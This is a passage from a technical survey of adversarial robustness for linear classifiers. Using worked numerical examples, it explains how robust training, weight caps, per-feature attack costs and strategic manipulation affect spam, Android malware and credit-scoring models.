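With 50 examples and 999 noise features, some combination of the noise features is bound to separate the two classes perfectly in the training data, typically with a gap of about 4.5 on each side. The signal's gap is 6. A max-margin classifier weights the signal and the noise in proportion to their gaps. When the adversary moves the training examples, the signal's gap falls to 1.5 while the noise's gap stays at 4.5, so the classifier shifts weight towards the noise.

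| Training | Signal weight relative to noise weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 : 4.5 | nearly 100% | 97.7% |
| Robust, budget 4.5 | 1.5 : 4.5 | 97.7% | 69.1% |

The percentages come from the formula that Clarysse and colleagues derive, using the typical gap of 4.5. They prove that error under attack rises steadily with the training budget whenever there are fewer examples than noise features.

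The result also holds for an adversary with a small limit on total change, who applies all of it to the feature with the largest weight, here the signal. It doesn't hold for an adversary who can change every feature. The accidental pattern spreads its weight over 999 features, so an adversary who can change each by 0.2 would reduce the pattern's margin by about 5, more than the 4.5 it provides. Robust training would then probably stop relying on the pattern.

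Tsipras and colleagues report that robust training can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on handwritten digits. This at first seems to contradict the finding of Clarysse and colleagues, but the difference between their adversaries helps explain it. Tsipras and colleagues used an adversary that could alter every pixel, so training discouraged reliance on every feature, including accidental patterns. The adversary of Clarysse and colleagues attacks only the signal, so training does not discourage reliance on accidental patterns.

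Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. They pasted photographs of birds onto unrelated backgrounds and let an adversary brighten or darken only the bird. Robust training increased the error under attack when there were fewer than about 200 training images and reduced it when there were more. The networks may have learned to use the backgrounds, which would fit the theorem's prediction of a shift to features without signal, but the reported errors don't directly show which parts of the image the networks relied on.

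When a spam filter uses thousands of word counts but has a small training set, training it to resist changes to a few known spam words could make it rely more on words that appeared in the spam sample by chance.

### Misleading features that look strong

More data would remove the accidental patterns but not a spurious correlation, which holds throughout the training data and fails elsewhere. Suppose all the legitimate mail in a training set came from one company, whose messages carry a standard footer. A missing footer would then be good evidence of spam in the training set but almost useless at another company.

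Robust training selects features by label strength, so it cannot identify such a feature. If the running example includes one with a label strength of 0.8 and the same kind of noise as the others, standard training gives it a weight of 1.6, or 12% of the total. Robust training at ε = 0.3 gives it a weight of 1.0, which is 42% of the total because the 25 weak features no longer have any weight.

| Relation of the extra feature to the label at test time | Clean accuracy, standard weights | Clean accuracy, robust weights |
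|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| None | 89.1% | 79.2% |
| Reversed | 79.9% | 63.6% |

The standard classifier copes better because its 25 genuine features, though weak, together outweigh the misleading one. The result would be different if the misleading features were weak and the genuine ones strong, since robust training would then remove the misleading ones. Wang, Pan and Wang's 2026 paper on adversarial perturbations and distribution robustness concerns this relation between resisting an attacker and coping with a changed population. To determine which case applies, an analyst needs data from another source or knowledge of how the data arose. The strength of each feature's association with the label isn't enough, and neither are the weights that survive robust training.

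### Training that goes in circles

The exact robust weights are also of little use if training doesn't find them. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between attacking and retraining does not always converge, even for a linear classifier on simple data with robust and non-robust features. In each round, the adversary uses the current weights to attack the whole original training set, and the defender then retrains to completion on the attacked data.

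Retraining after each attack can fail, as the running example shows. At ε = 0.3, the first attack lowers the label strength of each weak feature from 0.2 to −0.1. The defender retrains and gives these features negative weights. The adversary then raises their label strength to 0.5, and the defender gives them large positive weights. The next attack lowers their label strength to −0.1 again.

| Stage | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
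|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.0 | 0.4 | 92.1% | 55.6% |
| After rounds 1, 3, 5, … | 1.4 | −0.2 | 59.2% | 18.8% |
| After rounds 2, 4, 6, … | 1.4 | 1.0 | 89.1% | 38.5% |
| Exact robust solution | 1.4 | 0 | 84.1% | 75.8% |

The weak weights jump back and forth across zero and never settle there. At every stage the classifier is less accurate under attack than if the defender had done nothing. Someone who read the weights after an odd-numbered round would conclude that the weak features count against the class they actually indicate.

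The remedy in this example is to take small steps and recompute the attack after each one, as ordinary robust training does. The weak weights then shrink towards zero and hover around it, within a distance set by the step size. Solving the penalised problem directly avoids this hovering, because the formula already includes the adversary's best response to every set of weights.

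## Adversaries who change only a few features

Some attackers can change a few features a lot but have to leave the rest unchanged. A spammer might completely disguise only three words of a sales pitch, because disguising more would make the message unreadable. A limit on total change describes this attacker better than a limit on the change to each feature.

An attacker who can change the features by a total of B does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest weight, which lowers the margin by B times that weight. If the features are yes-or-no, each can change only once, so the attacker changes them in order of weight, starting with the largest. In both cases, the classifier is most vulnerable when a few weights are much larger than the rest. The defence is to keep the largest weights small and rely on more features.

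### The running example with a total budget

With standard weights of 2.0 and 0.4, an attacker with B = 2 moves the strong feature by 2 and leaves the 25 weak ones unchanged. This lowers the mean margin by 2 × 2.0 = 4.0, to zero, so accuracy drops from 92.1% to 50%.

The best robust weights come from the same method as before: find the permitted shift that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart, then compute the standard weights for the shifted data. The separation of the classes depends on the sum of the squared label strengths, so the attacker gains most by reducing the largest one first. Cutting the strong feature's label strength from 1.0 to 0.2 uses 0.8 of the budget. All 26 features are then level, and the remaining 1.2 lowers each of them by 0.046, to 0.154. The robust weights are therefore all equal. For other budgets, the rule is

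w_i ∝ min(a_i, c),

where the cap c is set so that the amounts cut from the label strengths add up to B. Soft thresholding, the rule for a per-feature adversary, keeps only the part of each label strength above ε. This rule keeps only the part below c.

| Total budget B | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Accuracy under attack | Same attack, standard weights | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
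| 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 87.8% | 87.1% | 91.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 84.6% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 78.4% | 50.0% | 88.0% |

Once the budget reaches 0.8, the weights are equal, and raising it further only shrinks their scale. No classifier, linear or not, can guarantee more than 78.4% accuracy at B = 2, because the attacker can always apply the levelling shift.

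On the same data, the per-feature adversary with ε = 0.3 led to a very different classifier that used only the strong feature. Each of the two robust classifiers does badly against the other's adversary.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Every feature may move by 0.3 | Total change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Strong feature only | 84.1% | 75.8% | 15.9% |
| All equal | 88.0% | 36.2% | 78.4% |

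Robust weights therefore rank features only relative to a particular adversary. The bottom row's weights make the strong feature look no more informative than a weak one, although its label strength is five times as large. In the middle row, the weak features look worthless, even though together they contain as much information as the strong one.

### When the attacker can do both

An attacker might also combine small changes to every feature with a large change to a few. In the running example, moving every weak feature by 0.2 removes all the information in the weak features. Moving the strong feature by 0.3 and then by another 0.7 removes the rest. A per-feature budget of 0.3 together with a total budget of 0.7 is therefore enough to reduce every classifier to guessing, although robust classifiers can cope with either budget alone.

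*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* proves a similar result for linear classifiers on a dataset like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The attacker can move every feature by twice the weak features' label strength. The attacker can also make a spatial change, such as slightly rotating or shifting an image. The proof models this change as swapping the strong feature into another position, chosen from an eighth of all positions.

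Suppose there are 400 features, and the weak ones have a label strength of 0.05. The strong feature can reach 50 positions. Weight on the other 350 positions only hurts the classifier, because the per-feature attack turns the weak features there against the right class. Within the 50 positions, the weights must be equal, because otherwise the attacker will move the strong feature to the position with the smallest weight. A classifier with 50 equal weights adds one strong feature to 49 weak ones. After the attack, the strong feature contributes at most 0.9 and the weak ones together contribute −2.45 on average, so the classifier does worse than chance.

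Resisting the per-feature attack requires concentrated weights, while resisting the spatial attack requires spread weights, so no linear classifier can do both. Neural networks can do better, but they also lose accuracy. On small colour photographs, a network trained against per-pixel changes classified 53.0% of images correctly under that attack, but only 3.5% when the attacker could also rotate and shift the images. A network trained on a mixture of attacks classified 35.3% correctly under the combined attack.

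### Deleting the most useful features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) introduced an early method for spreading weight across features. It addresses features that disappear after training, such as camera pixels that go dead or a word like "hurricane" that is common in spam for one season. To avoid guessing which features will vanish, the method prepares for the worst case, in which an adversary zeroes up to K features of each example.

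Deleting feature i removes y·w_i·x_i from the margin, so the adversary deletes the K features with the largest values of this product. A large weight on a feature that is already zero gives the adversary nothing to delete. The worst-case hinge loss for an example is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s),

where s is the sum of the K largest products. Training then minimises the total of these losses plus the usual penalty on squared weights.

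Computing s for fixed weights only requires sorting, but the training program has to choose the weights while the adversary's choice changes with them. Trying every possible set of K features would take far too long. Globerson and Roweis first let the adversary delete fractions of features. This doesn't help the adversary, because deleting part of one feature and part of another is never better than deleting all of the more valuable one. They then rewrite the adversary's maximum as a minimum:

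s = min over z of [ K·z + Σ_i max(0, y·w_i·x_i − z) ].

Suppose the products are 5, 3 and 1 and K is 2, so that s should be 5 + 3 = 8. With z = 2, the formula gives 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8. With z = 0 or z = 4 it gives 9, and no value of z gives less than 8. Here z acts as a cut-off between the features the adversary deletes and those it leaves.

The defender was already minimising over the weights and can now minimise over z at the same time. The result is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints, and standard software can find its global minimum. However, with 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, this program has over a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM.

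Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example. This seems closer to a camera with dead pixels, and it is less pessimistic. But they found no method for this version of the problem that was more efficient than trying every set of K features.

Their first test used 20 artificial features, one of which was much more informative than the others. As they deleted this feature from a growing share of the test examples, the SVM's error rose, but their method's error with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

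They then trained classifiers to separate 12 pairs of handwritten digits that are hard to tell apart, using 50 images of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. Their method lost less accuracy than the SVM. The deletions it was trained against were also easy to interpret. Removing the 50 most useful pixels made a 5 look like a 3, and a 9 look like a 7.

However, the pixels deleted from the test images were chosen at random, so the experiment didn't test the adversary that the method was designed for. Random deletion does less damage, so the best K was smaller than the number of deleted pixels. For 4s and 7s with 50 missing pixels, it was about 25.

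On two collections of email, with only 50 training messages each, the method again beat the SVM. On one collection it did so even when no words were missing, probably because the SVM had overfitted its few training examples or the mail had changed over time. On the other, the advantage disappeared once more than 20 of the 185 words were missing, because both classifiers then did no better than always guessing the more common class.

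### Adding a limit on the largest weight

The method of Globerson and Roweis still penalises squared weights, which allows a large weight on one very good feature. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, replaced this penalty with a cap on the largest absolute weight, a form of ℓ∞ regularisation. They argue that sparse weights make a classifier more vulnerable to an adversary who changes a few features, and that it should spread its weight across as many features as possible.

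Their adversary also has a slightly different budget. Each feature has a value, and the adversary may delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. The training problem needs a constraint for every such set. With 57 features of equal value and N = 10, that is over 43 billion per example. Dekel and colleagues reduce this to a linear program whose size grows only with the number of examples times the number of features. The reduction is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and approximate otherwise.

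A small experiment shows why spreading weight across features matters. It used 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features and 20% of the labels flipped. Two added features exactly copied the resulting labels. When one copy was deleted at test time, both an SVM and the paper's method still made no errors. When both were deleted, the SVM's error rate rose to 47.7%, almost as bad as guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the two copies. The paper's method had an error rate of 22%, close to the 20% that the flipped labels make unavoidable.

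But the comparison favours their method, because they gave each perfect feature a value of 10 and set N to 20, and so trained the classifier for exactly the deletion that followed. An analyst who didn't suspect those two features would have had less protection.

Dekel and colleagues also study corruption, in which the adversary chooses which features to change but random noise determines their new values. If 100 features with values between −1 and 1 have weights of at most C, an adversary who also chose the new values could shift the score by up to 100C. Random values mostly cancel, so the shift towards the wrong class exceeds about 30C at most 1% of the time. With many redundant features, the untouched ones can easily outweigh this noise.

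The main experiments used adversarial deletion, a better test than random deletion. The simulated adversary removed the features that contributed most to each correct prediction, relative to their value. The new methods clearly beat the SVM on three of the four datasets and, for deletion, on the fourth as well. They did about as well as the method of Globerson and Roweis on tumour data with 10 features and email data with 57, and much better on handwritten digits with 256 or 784 pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a classifier can spread its weight over them without losing much accuracy. Capping the weights helps little when few features are redundant.

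The digit results also depend on the value that Dekel and colleagues assigned to each pixel. They gave informative pixels higher values, so the adversary could delete fewer of them. When every pixel in the larger digit dataset had the same value, even a small N let the adversary ruin all the classifiers, including theirs.

### Bounded weights against Android malware

The best-known application is to Drebin, the linear Android malware detector described earlier. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, 2017) observe that an attacker who changes K of Drebin's yes-or-no features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. Their detector, Sec-SVM, is an ordinary SVM with an upper and a lower bound on every weight. The bounds can differ between features, which is useful when some are harder to change.

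They used 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones, trained on 30,000 apps at a time, and averaged the results of ten runs. Of more than a million features, they kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps. They measured the share of malware detected when the detector wrongly flagged 1% of benign apps.

The strongest simulated attacker knew the weights and changed the features with the largest weights first. It added features that made the app look benign and, in some tests, removed features that made it look malicious. It could not remove features listed in the app's manifest, such as permissions, because the app needs them to work.

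| Detector | Largest absolute weight | Changed features needed to cut detection to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | about 2.5 | 2 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 15 |

Demontis and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, although the ratio of 15 to 2 is 7.5. The best detector in the comparison caught more than 96% of unaltered malware, and Sec-SVM caught only slightly less. The best detector averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. Averaging also evens out the weights, but less thoroughly than Sec-SVM does, and the averaged detector's largest weight was about 1.

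Sec-SVM's weights are much less informative, however. Almost all of them have the same absolute value, so they show which class a feature points to but hardly rank the features. Against the ordinary SVM, the attacker most often added a call for reading text messages, which has a large weight and appears in only 2.4% of malware. Against Sec-SVM, the attacker gained about as much from changing one feature as another, and most often removed a call that appears in 46% of malware, more because the call is common than because of its weight.

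Nearly equal weights undermine Drebin's explanations of its decisions, because the choice of which features to list first becomes almost arbitrary. A sparse detector also uses fewer resources on a phone. Demontis and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between security and sparsity.

Spreading the weights evenly only raises the number of changes an attacker needs. With enough changes, malware can have almost the same features as a benign app, and no classifier that uses those features can tell them apart. Pierazzi and colleagues later used modified apps to evade Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin.

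### Measuring evenness

A second paper, by Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measures how evenly a classifier spreads its weight. The measure is

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d·‖w‖_∞),

the sum of the absolute weights divided by the number of features d times the largest absolute weight. It equals 1 when all weights have the same size and 1/d when only one is non-zero. In the running example, the standard weights have E = 12/(26 × 2) = 0.23. The all-equal weights have E = 1, and the strong feature alone has E = 0.04.

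To get some sparsity without losing all the evenness, the paper proposes a penalty that mixes the two:

(1 − ρ)·‖w‖₁ + ρ·‖w‖_∞.

The first term pushes the weights of weak features to zero, and the second limits the largest weight. Raising ρ from 0 towards 1 makes the classifier less sparse but more secure.

The paper compares SVMs with five penalties on spam, using 200 yes-or-no word features, and on PDF malware, using 114 keyword counts. Each training set had only 500 examples. On both tasks, the SVM with a pure ℓ∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more words or keywords. This fits the theory, because ℓ∞ is the dual of the ℓ1 norm, which measures total change. The mixed penalty gave reasonable security with many more zero weights. In an illustration with a handwritten 9, the SVMs with ℓ∞ and mixed penalties held up better against an attack with a limit on total change,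 while the ordinary SVM did better against one with a Euclidean limit.

On the PDF data, E was misleading. The SVM with the mixed penalty had a lower E than the ordinary SVM but resisted the attack better. E counts positive and negative weights alike, but this attacker could use only the negative ones. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them can break the file, and adding a keyword with a positive weight makes the file look more malicious.

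Consider two classifiers with four features each and the same total absolute weight.

| Weights | E | Largest drop in score from adding one unit | Largest drop from adding or removing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, −1, −1) | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |

According to E, the second classifier is more secure, which is correct if the attacker can both add and remove features. If the attacker can only add them, the first classifier is twice as hard to fool, and its weight of 5 does no harm. In the running example, all the weights are positive, so an attacker who could only raise feature values could not disguise a positive example as negative.

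The paper treats the problem as negligible because E still helped choose a good balance between security and sparsity. That seems fair when tuning one classifier, but E is a poor way to compare different classifiers unless the attacker can change features in both directions. If the attacker can't, it makes more sense to look at the largest weight the attacker can exploit.

### Recent tests

Newer comparisons suggest that evenly spread weights alone provide limited protection. In a 2025 competition on Android malware detection, entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested the detectors on apps from 2020 to 2022, and against attackers who could change 25, 50 or 100 features. Five detectors, including Sec-SVM, met the requirement to flag no more than 1% of benign apps.

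*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winner, a sequence of neural networks all trained on attacked examples. It detected up to 266% more of the altered malware than the runner-up. At the budget where this gap was widest, the runner-up caught at most about 27%, even if the winner caught everything. These budgets are well above the 15 changes that reduced Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60% in the original study, so the two results are compatible.

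The attackers in the competition could see the winner's outputs but not its internal workings. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say the winner succeeded partly because an attacker can't tell which network made the decision, which makes a step-by-step search harder. An attacker who knew the whole system might do better. But the worst attack on a linear classifier is easy to compute, so the classifier's measured robustness is less likely to be an overestimate.

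Some work considers attackers who can only add features. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that a linear detector adds up its evidence, so enough benign features can always cancel the malicious ones. Spreading the weight across more features increases the number of benign features needed but doesn't remove the weakness. A monotone detector avoids it because adding a feature can never lower its malware score. A linear classifier is monotone when it has no negative weights.

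However, a monotone detector cannot use evidence that an app is benign. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%. A linear classifier without negative weights also could not use suppressors like the one in the two-feature example, which needs a negative weight to cancel noise.

Their own detector, MalSets, tries to avoid this drawback by not adding up the evidence. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and, for each position in the list, keeps only the largest value among the app's features. It then combines these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding features can raise a maximum but never lower it, so it cannot lower the malware score.

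Herzog and colleagues compared MalSets with twelve other detectors, including Sec-SVM, on 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They simulated five attacks, each of which could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. None of the attacks got malware past MalSets, and under attack it had the highest F1 score of all the detectors. MalSets' guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who can remove or disguise the malicious features might still evade it.

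## When some features are cheaper to fake than others

A loan applicant can claim to own a home by ticking a box, but has to repay debts to lower the balance a credit bureau reports. A uniform budget, which limits the adversary to the same size of change in every feature, treats these changes as equally easy. When each feature has its own limit, the best weight for a feature may be zero even if standard training gives it the largest weight.

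### A budget for each feature

Suppose the adversary can move feature i by up to ε_i. The worst attack pushes every feature to its own limit and lowers the margin by Σε_i|w_i|. With independent, equal noise, the same argument as for a uniform budget gives robust weights of

w_i ∝ max(a_i − ε_i, 0).

A feature that nobody can alter has ε_i = 0 and keeps its standard weight.

In the running example, let the adversary move only the strong feature.

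| Budget for the strong feature | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Accuracy under attack | Same attack, standard weights | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 86.8% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 84.6% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 84.1% | 71.4% | 84.1% |

At a budget of 1.2, the 25 weak features do better without the strong one. But on the same data, a uniform budget of 0.3 leaves only the strong feature.

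If every ε_i is positive, dividing each feature by its ε_i turns the separate limits back into a uniform limit of 1. Scaling the features therefore also involves an assumption about how far an attacker can move each one.

An attacker with limited money may not be able to push every feature to its limit. Suppose moving feature i by one unit costs c_i, and the attacker will spend up to V to get past the classifier. Each unit of money spent on feature i lowers the margin by |w_i|/c_i, so the attacker spends it all on the feature with the largest ratio. The robust weights are then

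w_i ∝ min(a_i, λc_i),

where λ depends on V. This is the cap on large weights from the previous section, except that the cap is higher for features that are expensive to change. Suppose V = 2 and a unit of change costs 1 for the strong feature but 5 for each weak one. The strong feature then gets only a fifth of the weight of a weak one, and accuracy under attack is 83.1%, compared with 78.4% when every feature costs 1.

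### Changes that come in bundles

Separate budgets assume that the attacker can change one feature without affecting the others. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford et al., 2021) uses a more general limit, ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω describes which changes δ are plausible. A diagonal Ω gives each feature its own limit. Other choices can allow larger changes in directions where features normally vary together, as an applicant's age and number of dependents do. One such choice limits the Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the features' covariance matrix.

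Neural networks trained with non-uniform limits resisted attacks better than networks trained with uniform limits when the training changes had the same average size. This held for detecting malware, bad credit risks and Twitter spammers. The attacks used other researchers' methods, and some edited actual malware files. On malicious PDF files, the Mahalanobis version stopped 92.9% of attacks, compared with 87.4% for uniform limits and 11.1% for standard training.

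A linear classifier would gain nothing from the Mahalanobis limit in the running example. The attack lowers the margin by ε times the standard deviation of the score within a class, so accuracy under attack is

Φ( Σw_i·a_i / √(wᵀΣw) − ε ).

The fraction also determines clean accuracy, and ε is the same for all weights, so the standard weights remain the best. The networks' gains presumably came from their non-linearity or from data that do not fit two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. A covariance matrix also describes which changes are typical, and these may not be the changes that are easy for an adversary to make.

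Bundles also arise when software computes many features from a few raw fields. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) studies credit-card fraud, where a fraudster can change the amount, the time or the card, and the detector uses about 250 features derived from such fields. For instance, reducing a payment from 100 to 50 also reduces the card's total spending over the past hour by 50. Melo and colleagues apply each attack to the raw fields and then update the derived features, some exactly and others with an estimate. Training boosted decision trees on these attacks prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks, but reduced performance by 4–7% on unaltered transactions.

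For a linear classifier, the damage from changing a raw field depends on the combined weight of all the features it moves, and these weights can cancel. If the hourly total has a weight of 1 and the current payment a weight of −1, their combined contribution is the earlier spending in that hour, which is 1,100 before and after the change. A separate budget for each feature would penalise both weights, even though changing the payment can't affect this contribution.

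### Does a large movement mean a feature is safe?

Watching which features a simulated attacker changes might reveal the vulnerable ones. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) try this with linear regression in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*. In their bilevel model, which nests one optimisation inside another, a learner chooses weights while anticipating an adversary who will alter some examples to push the predictions towards false targets. If several alterations suit the adversary equally well, the model assumes the adversary picks the one worst for the learner.

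The model was tested on predicting wine quality and the prices of 414 houses. It predicted best when the adversary controlled one or two training examples. When the adversary controlled many more, the model overestimated the adversary and had roughly the same error as ordinary regression.

They also measured how far the adversary moved each feature. They took a small movement as a sign of vulnerability, because a slight change had been enough to fool the model. By this measure, a house's distance to the nearest station was the most resilient feature, while its longitude and transaction date were the easiest to exploit.

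For a linear model, the opposite interpretation seems more plausible. An adversary with a Euclidean budget moves the most heavily weighted features furthest, so a feature that barely moves may simply have a small weight. How far a feature moves also doesn't indicate how hard it is to fake. A surveyor can look up a house's longitude on a map, and Benfield and colleagues give the distance to a station as their example of a tempting lie.

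Their limit on the adversary also doesn't restrict the length of the altered list of features, only requiring it to point in nearly the same direction as the original. A seller who doubled every figure would stay within the limit, since the direction wouldn't change, and would double the predicted price because the model has no constant term.

### An attacker who weighs costs

*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) directly models the profit an adversary loses by changing its data. The adversary controls the "bad" class, such as spam, and chooses how to transform its features. Each bad case that gets past the classifier earns a profit, but the profit shrinks the more the case is changed. A spammer who sends only journal announcements would evade the filter but sell nothing. The operator sees the transformed data and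 chooses the best classifier for them. At equilibrium, the adversary has chosen the transformation that earns the most profit once the operator's response is taken into account.

They then judge features by the classifier's error at equilibrium. In the following example, half the cases are bad, every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary can multiply the bad cases' values by any constant. The adversary gains 1 for each undetected bad case, minus the penalty for each unit of change.

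| Attribute | Gap between class means | Penalty per unit | Initial error | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.0 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| X2 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| X3 | 3.0 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

X3 starts as the best attribute but becomes the worst at equilibrium. X1 is the hardest to change, but X2 ends up with the lowest error because it separates the classes better and the difficulty of changing it still deters most manipulation.

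Much of the extra error for X3 falls on good cases. Halving the bad cases' values reproduces the reported 23% error rate. It raises the share of bad cases that pass from 7% to 11%, and the share of good cases that the classifier blocks from 7% to 34%.

These are Bayesian classifiers, which compare how likely a case's values are in each class rather than multiplying each attribute by a fixed weight. The results therefore concern how useful an attribute is to the classifier and don't directly show what its coefficient in a linear model should be.

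A larger simulation used five attributes with different distributions and penalties, and compared all 31 possible subsets. Here 30% of the cases were bad.

| Attributes used | Initial error | Estimated equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|
| X5 | 4.8% | 30.0% |
| X1 | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| X2 and X5 | 2.0% | 23.4% |
| X1 and X2 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| X1, X2 and X3 | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| All five | 0.6% | 6.1% |

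The penalty alone does not predict which attributes will stay useful against an adversary. X5 has the lowest initial error of any single attribute and the highest penalty, yet its equilibrium error is as high as if the classifier let every case through. X1 has the lowest penalty but is the most robust to the adversary's changes. Its values vary widely among bad cases and little among good ones, and the adversary cannot match both the average and the spread of the good class by multiplying by a constant.

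The equilibrium errors are approximate because an exact search over every subset would take too long. The approximation finds the adversary's best change to each attribute separately. In a test with two other attributes, it gave an error of 3.4%, while the exact equilibrium error was 5.6%.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also simulated 25 yes-or-no attributes, as in a spam filter, and compared all 2,300 sets of three. The estimated equilibrium error ranged from 5.1% to 50.7%. The ten best sets all included an attribute present in 99% of bad cases and 5% of good ones. The ten worst all included one present in 90% of bad cases and 5% of good ones. These two attributes would look almost equally useful on clean data, but the second was much easier to hide.

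Their case study used 5,850 loan applications from Lending Club, an online lender that checked credit reports but never verified some details, such as home ownership. A classifier was right 90% of the time on the original data and about 61% when applicants could change everything for free. Accuracy was 72.3% when improving any of five credit-report attributes by one level cost $500, and costs between $300 and $600 gave similar results. Accuracy was still 70.9% when the classifier used only the half of the attributes that performed best individually after manipulation.

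These figures are weak evidence about real borrowers. To get enough bad cases, the researchers included withdrawn or rejected applications after lowering the applicants' credit scores, cutting their incomes to a third and tripling two measures of debt. The high initial accuracy and the benefit of making credit-report data harder to fake are therefore both partly artificial, the latter because the researchers had altered two of the five protected attributes.

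### When everyone wants a higher score

Almost all loan applicants want a higher score. Robust training instead assumes that every example moves towards the wrong class, which would mean that reliable borrowers try to look like defaulters.

In the running example, let +1 stand for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who default. Suppose some borrowers raise the strong feature by 1.2. The lender knows this and adjusts the weights and the threshold.

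| Who changes the strong feature | Label strength left | Best strong and weak weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.0 | 2.0 and 0.4 | 92.1% |
| All applicants raise it | 1.0 | 2.0 and 0.4 | 92.1% |
| Only defaulters raise it | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 85.9% |
| Each class moves it towards the other | 0 | 0 and 0.4 | 84.1% |

If everyone manipulates the feature equally, the lender only has to raise the threshold, but uneven manipulation reduces accuracy. For example, if a random half of each class raised the feature by 1.2, the added spread would reduce accuracy to about 90.6%, even if the lender adjusted the weights.

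Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, build a decision rule around such differences. Each person receives a payment equal to the score and bears a cost that grows with the square of any change in behaviour. If behaviour k has a manipulation cost α_k and a person's skill at manipulation is γ, the best change is γw_k/α_k. The person's score then rises by

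γ·Σ w_k²/α_k.

Here, unlike with a fixed budget, people change a behaviour more when its weight is larger, so doubling the weight quadruples the resulting rise in the score. The constant term can offset this rise if γ is the same for everyone, but when γ varies, the rise adds error and the rule should put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. The method chooses weights that minimise prediction error after people have responded to them.

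In one simulation, chosen to show how standard methods can fail, the first of three behaviours predicts the outcome best but is also the easiest to manipulate.

| Decision rule | Weights on the three behaviours | Squared error without manipulation | Squared error with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.04, 0.06, 0.12 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once on manipulated data | 0.06, 2.09, −1.68 | 3.3 | 626 |
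| Retrained 100 times on all past data | 0.32, 0.75, −0.06 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Costs included from the start | 0.50, 0.54, −0.10 | 9.2 | 1.9 |

Retraining eventually works, but it leads to some very bad decisions first. If each round uses only the latest data, the rule alternates between high and low weights on the first behaviour, much like the cycling in adversarial training described earlier. The cost-aware rule does better with manipulation than without it because people with more of the first behaviour were ten times more skilled at manipulating, so their manipulation helped identify them.

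The lasso can make the problem worse because it selects features only by how well they predict the outcome in unmanipulated data. In another simulation, increasing the lasso's penalty removed the hard-to-fake feature before the easy-to-fake one, which was more predictive.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app modelled on those of lenders that base credit limits on phone use. To estimate manipulation costs, they offered randomly chosen participants money for changing one behaviour, such as a small payment for every text sent, and measured how much that behaviour changed. Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls.

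They then promised rewards of up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people the app classified as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw the exact rule. The weights for income, in US cents per action, were as follows:

| Behaviour | Estimated manipulation cost | Lasso weight | Cost-aware weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
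| Incoming texts | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The cost-aware rule reduced the weight on outgoing calls by 13% and that on outgoing texts by 73%. When participants could see the rule, its typical error in the income payments was $3.66, compared with $3.87 for the lasso. Across all three outcomes tested (income, intelligence and phone activity), its typical error was $4.31, which was 13% lower than the lasso's $4.93.

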